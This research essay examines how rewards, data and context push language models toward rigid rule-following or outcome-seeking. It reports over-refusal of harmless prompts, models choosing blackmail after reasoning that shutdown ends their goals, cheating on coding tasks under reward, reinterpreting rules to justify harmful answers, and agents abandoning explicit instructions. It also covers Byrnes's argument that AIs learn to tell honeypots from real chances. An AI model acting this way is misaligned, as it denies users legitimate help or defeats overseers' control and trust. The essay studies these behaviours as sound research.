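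Researchers who train models have to choose specific rewards. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt and nothing for an unsafe one. On prompts that are merely sensitive, it gives up to 0.5 points for a safe answer and 1 more for complying with the request. If the scorer counts refusals as safe, a needless refusal loses 1 point and a harmful answer loses 1.5. Leaving aside some smaller penalties, refusing therefore scores better once the chance that a prompt is harmful exceeds 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%, a far more permissive threshold than one in 1,000.

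### The same conduct from different motives

An agent's threshold is weak evidence of its motive. Elkan notes that multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change which decisions are best, so an observer can infer the ratio of H to R from an agent's choices, but not what the agent is trying to avoid.

One agent may refuse at 1% because it thinks a harmful answer would do 99 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Another may care nothing about damage and refuse at 1% because its trainers deduct 99 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for a needless refusal. A third may have a norm-following desire. If it regards the two errors as equally bad but also places a value B on refusing itself, whatever follows, it refuses when *p* > (R − B)/(R + H). That threshold is also 1% when B = 0.98R. All three agents make the same decision about every request, and an observer could tell them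 apart only by changing the damage or the deductions.

Even refusing a request that is *certainly* harmless would not prove that an agent values the rule. An agent would refuse if B were greater than R, but an agent that only minimizes penalties might also refuse if nobody penalized it for refusing.

Anthropic worries that if Claude were trained on a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Such a model would look like a rule worshipper, but it would follow the rule out of a desire to avoid blame, so it would not be a counterexample to the claim that outcome-focused desires win.

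### Training one model under several penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested how much penalties for errors affect a model's caution. They studied models saying "I don't know", which resembles refusal because it avoids a penalized error but gives up a possible good answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They varied λ and kept almost everything else the same.

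| Points lost for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence at which answering pays | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Answered almost always; about 15% of answers wrong |
| 1 | 50% | Abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones; under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 91% | Abstained on over 95% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones; under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 95% | Abstained on everything |

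The penalty moved the model's behavior in the predicted direction, but the model trained with λ = 20 went further than its penalty justified. Abstaining on everything earns 0 points, while the λ = 10 model averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20, so a model of the same size could have done much better.

The λ = 10 model nearly ended up the same way. Around step 80 of training, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, and this rate fell back to 10% only by step 300. This is probably because abstaining was best while the model still made many mistakes. If a model then stops answering altogether, training cannot reward it for answering, even once its answers would be reliable, so it can stay rigid without any desire to follow a rule.

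The effect also appears outside puzzles. When the researchers trained a larger model on competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from near zero to 34%. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

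Much ordinary training and testing corresponds to λ = 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response. This is the opposite of the R = 0 case. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. They propose stating the penalty in the instructions, for example 9 points for a wrong answer if the model should answer only when more than 90% confident.

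Telling a model about a penalty may not be enough to change its behavior. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. Some recognized their uncertainty while reasoning but answered anyway. A model that wanted the highest score under the stated rules would have abstained more often. Answering despite the penalty seems to have been a habit left by earlier rewards, although it looks like a desire for results.

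Models can act on their own confidence, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below 38.6%, without being given a threshold. By the formula above, that threshold is best when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.63 points.

### A toy model of drift

The threshold formula identifies the best policy, but does not show how training moves an agent toward it. A toy model can illustrate that movement, though it does not describe any real training run.

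Suppose that in conflict cases an agent keeps the rule with probability *s* and otherwise goes for the better outcome. Training adjusts a single number *t*, and *s* is its logistic function:

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

At *t* = 0 the agent keeps the rule half the time. As *t* rises, *s* approaches 100%, and as *t* falls, *s* approaches 0%. Training changes *t* in whichever direction increases the average reward. The slope of the average reward with respect to *t*, known as the gradient, is

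*s*(1 − *s*) × (reward for the rule − reward for the outcome).

Suppose success at the task earns 1 point and keeping the rule earns 0. Trainers detect violations with probability *q* and deduct 5 points for each one they detect. Going for the outcome then earns 1 − 5*q* points on average. The gradient is *s*(1 − *s*)(5*q* − 1), which changes sign at *q* = 0.2.

At *q* = 0.1, going for the outcome earns an average of 0.5 points. For an agent that starts at *s* = 50%, the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125. If each training step adds the current gradient to *t*, the agent keeps the rule 10% of the time after about 26 steps and 1% of the time after about 215. At *q* = 0.3, going for the outcome loses an average of 0.5 points, so the gradient starts at +0.125 and *s* rises to 90% and then 99% in the same numbers of steps.

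The two runs are symmetrical, so this model gives outcomes no intrinsic advantage. The same agent becomes a rule-keeper if trainers catch three in ten violations and a rule-breaker if they catch one in ten.

Drift slows near either extreme because *s*(1 − *s*) becomes small. When an agent almost always does one thing, training includes few examples of the alternative to compare it with. This may be part of why the puzzle-solving model got stuck abstaining on everything, since it received the same reward every time.

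### Which errors the graders notice

Graders can also overlook needless refusals. Suppose they deduct the same number of points for both errors, but notice 90% of harmful answers and only 10% of needless refusals. The average penalty for a harmful answer is then nine times that for a needless refusal, so the model scores best by refusing whenever the probability of harm exceeds 10%, instead of 50%. A developer could unintentionally train a model to over-refuse this way. Overlooking violations has the opposite effect, shifting the model toward pursuing outcomes.

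Using a single detection probability also means assuming that the agent cannot tell which violations trainers will detect. If it can, it drifts toward the selective rule-breaking described earlier, even when the average detection rate is above 0.2.

For this reason Byrnes, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, doubts that developers can instill good desires with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the prison unguarded, the prisoner will still take the chance to escape, because punishment has taught him which attempts fail without removing his wish to get out. The comparison is persuasive for an agent that can tell real opportunities from fake ones, as Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to do. For an agent that can't, honeypots raise *q*,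 and the toy model predicts drift toward the rule.

### Training without conflict cases

If training contains no conflict cases, the reward doesn't push the AI either way. Its behavior when a conflict arises then depends on how it generalizes from everything else it has learned. Byrnes grants that a built-in preference for simpler lessons could break the tie, but not once an AI has seen rule-breaking rewarded.

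Over-refusal shows generalization favoring the rule. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B learned to refuse harmful prompts, they came to resist more than 90% of them but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The needless refusals appeared early in training. A training update on one prompt also changes a model's responses to other prompts, especially those it processes similarly, and the measured influence of harmful prompts on harmless but harmful-sounding ones stayed high throughout training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also found that models were more likely to refuse a harmless request the closer its meaning was to the content that had come to trigger refusals.

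Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data does not remove this influence. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that updates from harmful examples push the model toward refusing lookalikes, and treats this as a problem even when training pairs the lookalikes with helpful answers. Whether the model refuses them then depends on whether the harmful examples or the helpful answers have the stronger effect.

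Rewards can also interact in ways that the toy model omits. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for helpfulness on harmless prompts and, on harmful prompts, for harmful reasoning followed by a safe final answer. The aim was to teach the model to recover from bad starts. The model soon learned to give safe answers, and the reward for harmful reasoning then dominated training. Because a shared limit restricted how far the model could change on both kinds of prompt, over-refusal got worse, even though the reward on harmless prompts favored helping.

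A threshold learned in one setting also may not carry over to another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to tools still represent much of the information about whether a request is harmful, but refuse at a different threshold. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. Training that covers conflict cases only in conversation may therefore not fully determine how an agent acts in other settings.

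### When there is a third option

The toy model allows only two acts: keeping the rule, which earns 0 points, and violating it openly, which earns 1 − 5*q* points. If the agent finds a third act that completes the task without a penalty, that act earns 1 point, more than either of the others whenever there is any chance of detection. Training then favors the third act at both *q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3.

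The third option may be what the developer wanted. If a user asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, Anthropic suggests Claude can say which ones not to combine, and why. Developers can also build such an option into the surrounding system. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to their λ = 10 model first and passed any it declined to successively less cautious models. The chain solved 88.1% of puzzles, versus 84% for the model that always answered.

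But the third option may also be a violation that graders do not recognize, which is what a search for loopholes would find. More capable agents should find both kinds of third option more often, so penalties that push a weaker model toward rigid refusal may push a stronger one toward these options instead.

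## What happens when the training signal is changed

If the training signal sets the direction of drift, changing the signal should change the direction. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2023, first by varying how much safety data a model received, and later by changing what the data contained and what the graders rewarded.

### More safety data, more refusals

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta varied the amount of safety data while developing the chat models. Meta trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, answers to risky prompts became much safer and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the models also refused harmless prompts more often. Even with all the safety data, these false refusals made up only about 0.05% of responses to ordinary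 prompts, which is why they didn't noticeably lower the average. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had picked because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found a large effect with far fewer examples. They took 20,000 general instructions and added 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model much less harmful. With 2,000, the model responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, although it still answered general instructions normally. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few safe prompts that look unsafe for the model to learn when not to refuse.

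Over-refusal can also build up within one training run. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B over-refused very little at first, but more as training went on and their safety improved. In the study of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B described earlier, needless refusals appeared early, so the timing probably depends on the training method.

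For its next generation of models, Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers, to teach the models which requests look alarming but are fine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than models with 70 billion to become about equally safe. If capability by itself weakened rules, we might expect the larger models to need more. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because a chat model answering a single question has little to gain from breaking a rule.

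The dose studies show that developers can make a model more likely to refuse by training it on more refusals. They don't show whether the model learns to give a rule more weight or just to apply it in more situations.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, because it was judging the user's apparent intent rather than how dangerous the information was.

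Their alternative, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, a model reads the safety policy that applies to a request, reasons about it and writes a response. Another model filters out the unsafe responses, and the developers train on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompt. They use these examples to teach three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

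The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader scores how well the final response complies with the policy (*s*, from 0 to 1), and another scores how helpful it is (*h*, from 0 to 1). The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A response can count as helpful because it does what the user asked or because it serves the user's broader goals, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative.

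Suppose a full answer to a request would be dangerous but an outline would not. (The scores here are invented.) The full answer (*h* = 1, *s* = 0) earns nothing, a bare refusal (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1) earns 0.1, and an outline (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1) earns 0.6. Unlike a reward that ignores needless refusals, this one gives the model a reason to look for the most useful safe response. It also leaves some room for trading safety for helpfulness. A response that the grader considers a minor violation (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.8) would earn 0.72, more than the outline.

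Yuan and colleagues used a recipe similar to o4-mini's to train two models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because bare refusals get the lowest mark on that scale.

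Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-5, which was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways.

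Changing the reward made a model less rigid without making it less safe. Its reasoning doesn't clearly show that it stopped following a rule and started caring about outcomes. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 places the request under a policy heading, "highly actionable instructions", and concludes that it must leave out the details, which looks more like applying a better rule. The graders could not tell whether the model cared about outcomes or was following a rule, because they see only the prompt and the final response. That makes this a behaviorist reward in Byrnes's sense, and a model that wants to prevent harm gets the same reward as one that wants a high score.

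### Explaining a refusal without announcing it

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, made a much smaller change, to the wording of refusals in safety training data. A typical refusal starts with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a rationale, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal. They took 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data, rewrote the responses in several ways, and trained a separate model on each version, along with 1,024 general instructions. Every version taught the model not to help with the same harmful requests.

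The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Responses in the safety data | Safe lookalike prompts answered | Malicious prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale, then refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
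| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Removing the refusal statement nearly doubled the share of safe requests resembling malicious ones that the model answered. It made the model slightly less safe on the direct malicious requests shown here, but the models with and without the statement were about equally safe on four tests that used adversarial wording.

Models that learned to open their rationales with "Thank you for asking!" refused many more harmless requests than models that learned the rationales alone, even though the phrase contains no prohibition. This result is especially informative about motive, because a model that had come to value a rule against assisting harm would have no reason to apply it more broadly after learning a polite opening. The result makes much more sense if a fixed opening helps training link surface features of a request to a stock response.

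Kim and Kim tested that link by attaching the refusal statement only to requests containing one chosen word. The model trained with the statement on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% for the rationale-only model and 88% to 90% for the models trained with other words. But the share of harmless questions about money that were answered fell from 60% to 42% or less in all five models, whichever word was chosen.

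This is the strongest training evidence so far that over-refusal is a response to cues. But it comes from small models and a few hundred safety examples, and a frontier model with far more varied training may depend less on its opening words.

### Moral advice and stated ethics

A refusal rate shows what a model does but says little about what it values. Two studies looked at moral judgments instead.

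Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the choices of language models and people in moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, which also appeared as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. As Cheung explained to 404 Media, people tend to prefer harm that results from inaction over harm they cause by acting. This omission bias was stronger in the models, which usually endorsed doing nothing. Most models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. PsyPost reports that the models showed both biases on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, while human participants showed neither. In the final part of the study, the researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and cautiously traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

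A preference for inaction could come from a norm-following desire, such as a desire not to cause harm oneself, but the bias toward "no" could not. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to step into a family quarrel, and also when asked whether to stay out of it. A model following a norm against interfering would advise staying out both times. At least part of the models' apparent restraint is therefore a habit of saying "no".

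Still, the finding counts against a sweeping version of the default claim, that ordinary training moves models toward a focus on outcomes regardless of what it rewards. Chatbot fine-tuning is a very common kind of training, and it appears to have moved these models toward inaction. But a model giving advice has no task of its own to complete, so it may not be a mixed agent in the relevant sense.

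In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to instill particular ethical outlooks in a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts. They wrote four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties that hold whatever the consequences), virtue-based, and one for an agent subordinate to humans. The helpful model answered harmful requests, and a larger model criticized and rewrote each answer to follow one of the constitutions. The researchers then trained a copy of Mistral on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

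All four copies became much safer, but they also came to express different views. The researchers asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements. Consequentialist training increased agreement with utilitarian statements and reduced agreement with deontological ones, and deontological training did the opposite. The shifts appeared even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

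In a rare comparison, researchers trained copies of one model toward either consequentialism or deontology, using the same prompts and the same number of examples. They scored how clearly each copy showed the intended outlook, out of 8. After broad safety training, the consequentialist copy scored 8 and the deontological copy 6. After narrow training, the scores were 7 and 8, respectively. Neither outlook was consistently easier to instill, although the scores are based on rankings and quite crude.

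They also measure only what the models say about ethics, which need not match what an agent wants. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model's stated views and behavior could differ. Their model without safety training would reject a prejudiced claim when asked for its opinion, then write an argument for the same claim when told to. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments. Del Pinal and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training can shift what models say about ethics in either direction, but weak evidence about desires.

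### Teaching reasons along with behavior

The previous studies mostly dealt with models that were too cautious or that simply obeyed users. Anthropic has also tried to correct models that pursue their assigned goals too ruthlessly. Its tests are fictional conflict cases in which a model with a strong goal can protect or advance that goal through blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

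In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to resist temptations to misbehave. The model originally misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples using added instructions, such as to act transparently and within established norms, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation, and training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

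In a quite different dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior to about 1%, which is about as well as 85 million tokens of the improved examples did. Misbehavior stayed at 19% if Claude did not first rewrite the responses to fit its constitution more closely.

So the reasons in the training data seemed to have more effect than the actions alone. In one published example from before the training, the model reasons that shutdown would end its ability to serve its goal, and decides on blackmail. After training on the advice data, it rejects blackmail in a similar scenario because "the integrity with which I pursue goals matters." That sounds like a norm-following desire, but the model also mentions a concern about outcomes, that it would set a precedent for how AIs behave under threat. We can't tell from the passage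 which consideration led the model to reject blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the original misbehavior on a gap in the safety training, and do not think rewards for achieving results caused it. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it gave little guidance on how to act as an agent with tools. Without that guidance, they argue, the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training it on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

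If this explanation is right, a model can behave like a ruthless outcome-seeker even if no reward made it one. The result also fits the earlier point about training without conflict cases, except that Sonnet 4 generalized toward the assigned goal instead of the rule.

### A narrow rule may teach self-protection

Generalization also explains the earlier worry that a rigid rule about recommending professional help could teach Claude to care about covering itself. Anthropic has observed that training a model to behave in a narrow way often changes its broader understanding of what it is. If training rewards Claude for following the rule even when that doesn't help the person, "I protect myself" explains its behavior better than "I care about this person." A model that learns this explanation may act on it in situations unrelated to emotional support.

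A model that wants to avoid blame might refer a lonely user to a therapist and, in another conversation, hide a mistake in its code for the same reason. Developers who responded with stricter rules could strengthen its desire to avoid blame.

Anthropic calls this a risk but reports no experiment on it. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a model only on examples about harassment, and this changed what it said about ethics as a whole, which supports the general premise. Their result doesn't show that a model would learn self-protection. Training a model to recommend professional help might equally teach it that it cares about safety or that it should know its limits. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on the bare rule and another on the same rule with its reasons, then checking how often each hides mistakes in unrelated work.

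This worry is one reason Anthropic prefers good judgment to strict rules in most situations and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*. The company still sees a place for firm rules where errors would be very harmful or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

### Rewarding models for breaking their rules

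Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later training also rewarded harmless behavior. The finding therefore doesn't show whether explained principles would survive a signal that works against them. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions containing the same five rules, including rules against helping anyone cause serious harm and against gaming evaluations. One constitution gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. A third derived the other rules from the value of serving American interests. The researchers then rewarded the trained models for breaking the rules.

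In one experiment, the researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised in a particular way and penalized harmful answers to undisguised requests. After 60 training steps, the share of disguised test requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was still 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the slower change in the others.

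The second experiment used coding tasks on which a model could earn reward by cheating. This is close to the situation Tyre described, in which a grader scores results and a rule stands in the way. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, and rewarding them for following the constitution during the same training did not reduce the cheating. The constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, which were unlike the training tasks.

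The constitution-trained models' reasoning suggests that they reinterpreted their rules rather than giving them less weight. Before 92% of their harmful answers in the first experiment, they argued that the rules did not apply, in one case because the requested item was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. The arguments may be rationalizations produced once a model is already inclined to answer, but either way the model still professes a rule that no longer controls what it does.

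The reasons in the constitutions made little difference to any of this. This finding is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, despite the apparent tension, because reasons may help a model extend good behavior to new situations without helping it resist a reward for bad behavior. American interests are also an odd reason for a rule against causing harm, and a more natural one might have worked better. Khursheed and colleagues mention earlier work by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules.

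### Is one direction easier to reach?

Across these experiments, training moved models toward needless refusal, more useful safe answers and cheating, and away from blackmail. In each case, the change followed from what the researchers rewarded or demonstrated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that outcome-focused desires grow during training regardless of the signal. But the results don't establish that rigid rule-following and outcome-focused desires are equally easy to produce.

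Nobody can compare 2,000 extra refusals with 60 steps of reinforcement learning as amounts of training, because the models, methods and behaviors were all different. Over-refusal is also a doubtful example of movement toward a rule if much of it is a response to cues. Del Pinal and colleagues matched the number of examples, but they measured opinions. A proper test would start with one agent that cares about both a rule and an outcome. In cases where the two conflict, researchers would reward one copy for keeping the rule and another for getting the better outcome, using rewards of the same size, and count the training steps each copy needed to change. They would then reverse the rewards. An intrinsic advantage for outcomes would show up as faster movement toward outcomes or a slower return to the rule.

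Evidence on the durability of trained norms is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming degraded only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities, and another in which a small fraction of conflicting data erased the effects of alignment training.

Even if both directions were equally easy, developers might not push equally hard in both. Kutasov and colleagues note that AI companies are rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning on outcomes and that standard safety data may not keep up. Models could then drift toward focusing on outcomes in most real training runs because most of the reward is for results. That would support consequentialist dominance as a description of current practice, but its cause would be the training mix, which developers could in principle change, and not the desires themselves.

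The experiments provide even less evidence about models at the limit of capability. Most used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with mid-sized and small Claude models and say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completion training suits stronger models especially well, but the models they compare, o3 and GPT-5, differ in much more than capability. A more capable model might understand the purpose of a rule better and so need less training to follow it sensibly. It might also be better at finding an argument that the rule doesn't apply, or at noticing when nobody is grading. None of these experiments compared models of different sizes in a way that would show which effect is larger.

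## Drift during long tasks, toward constraints and away from them

Experiments that retrain a model change its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights usually stay fixed during a task, but the model's behavior can still drift because each action also depends on the context. This is all the text the model is working from, made up of its instructions, the messages and files it has read, and the record of what it has done so far. The model takes action *a* with probability P(*a* | θ, *c*), where θ is the weights and *c* is the context. Every step adds to *c*, so the probabilities can change while θ stays the same.

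Each step adds some of the model's own conduct to its context, so drift can reinforce itself. As an invented example, suppose an agent starts with a 5% chance of breaking a rule in each task, and each violation already in its context adds 8 percentage points. By the twelfth task, the average chance of a violation is about 12%, although 54% of runs contain no violation. An agent that copied its own compliance would instead comply more steadily, so copying doesn't inherently favor breaking rules or following them.

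### Copying the record

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt set a goal, either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies held. The agent then received news stories and emails from stakeholders that promoted the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent put into stocks fitting its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

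All four models drifted, in both directions. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents with a profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The difference may reflect the models' preferences or just the wording of the messages. Describing the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. Pressure worked best when it appealed to dispositions that developers train into models. For example, an email explaining how the agent could help pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand.

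Profit and emissions are both outcomes, so drift in either direction is not drift toward a rule. The relevant norm was to follow the system prompt, and the drift was away from that norm and toward whichever outcome the messages recommended.

In a harder version, agents first pursued profit as a means to lower emissions, then had to switch to emissions once the fund reached a target. Drift grew with the length of the first phase, and more of it came from failing to sell old stocks than from buying the wrong new ones. Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of these examples. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behavior,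 but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit experiment and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and in the longest goal-switching test only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

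A model that copies its earlier behavior can also look rigid. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Messages favoring profit also encouraged this, but the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately under the same pressure. An observer who saw only the later steps might think Qwen and Sonnet were attached to an old rule, when they may have been continuing a pattern.

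A smaller experiment comes closer to a conflict between a rule and an outcome. Menon and colleagues told agents to order an emergency-room queue by putting insured patients first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and administrators sent messages pressing the agents to go by medical need instead. Most of the newer models kept to the original instruction. This is weak evidence against the claim that outcome-focused desires always win, because nothing shows that the models cared about the simulated patients. It also isn't a case of following a rule so rigidly that it defeats the rule's purpose, because putting insured patients first was never meant to save the sickest.

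### Coding agents that abandoned an instruction

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on small software projects. Each run had twelve tasks in random order, and each task asked the agent to add a feature. Standing instructions in the system prompt told it which of two values to favor:

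- **Efficiency or security:** payment functions either reuse an earlier login check to save time, or check again before every sensitive operation.
- **Convenience or security:** the agent either writes test passwords into the code or keeps them out.
- **Utility or privacy:** the agent either exports user records intact or anonymizes them.

The researchers tested instructions in both directions for each pair, with and without comments in the code that argued for the opposite value. They ran each condition ten times per model, for a total of 360 runs. The instructions were hard to miss, since they were about 100 to 300 lines long, used words like "MUST", and gave examples for each part of the project. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about an outside audit. A program checked the code for violations, and another model separately judged whether each one was deliberate.

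GPT-5 mini's behavior changed most when the instructions favored efficiency and the comments favored security. By the judge's count, it never deliberately violated the instruction at first but did so every time by step nine. It showed no such drift when the two were reversed. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also increasingly refused to put passwords in the code, and anonymized records they were told to export intact. GPT-5 mini nearly always broke the instruction about records when there were comments, but never did without them.

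Grok Code Fast 1 moved the other way. Its instructions required it to anonymize every record, without exceptions, but it encountered complaints in the comments that anonymizing reduced accuracy. The model exported full records and said so in its messages to the user. Saebo and colleagues suggest that it may have had weaker safety training than the other two.

Some violations were probably accidental. Even without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the test passwords, but the judge did not find that they had planned to. The study also does not establish why deliberate violations became more common as a run went on. The agents had read more arguments by then, but they also had more of their own violations to copy. Researchers could separate these causes by removing the earlier violations from the context and leaving the comments in place.

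### Which side was the norm?

GPT-5 mini's move toward security looks like a constraint on what code may do gaining influence at the expense of a result, efficiency. It could also show a consequentialist desire overriding the norm of following instructions, since the agent abandoned an explicit instruction and may have done so because it wanted payments to be safe.

The agent could equally have written the same code because of a rule it learned in training, such as "always check the login before moving money". In that case, a norm-following desire outweighed an instruction meant to make the software faster.

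Third, the agent may have changed its mind about which rule was in force. In the privacy experiment, the most severe comment was an official-looking notice, effective immediately, that forbade what the standing instructions required. An agent that believed the notice may have been obeying what it took to be a newer and more authoritative order, without any change in its desires.

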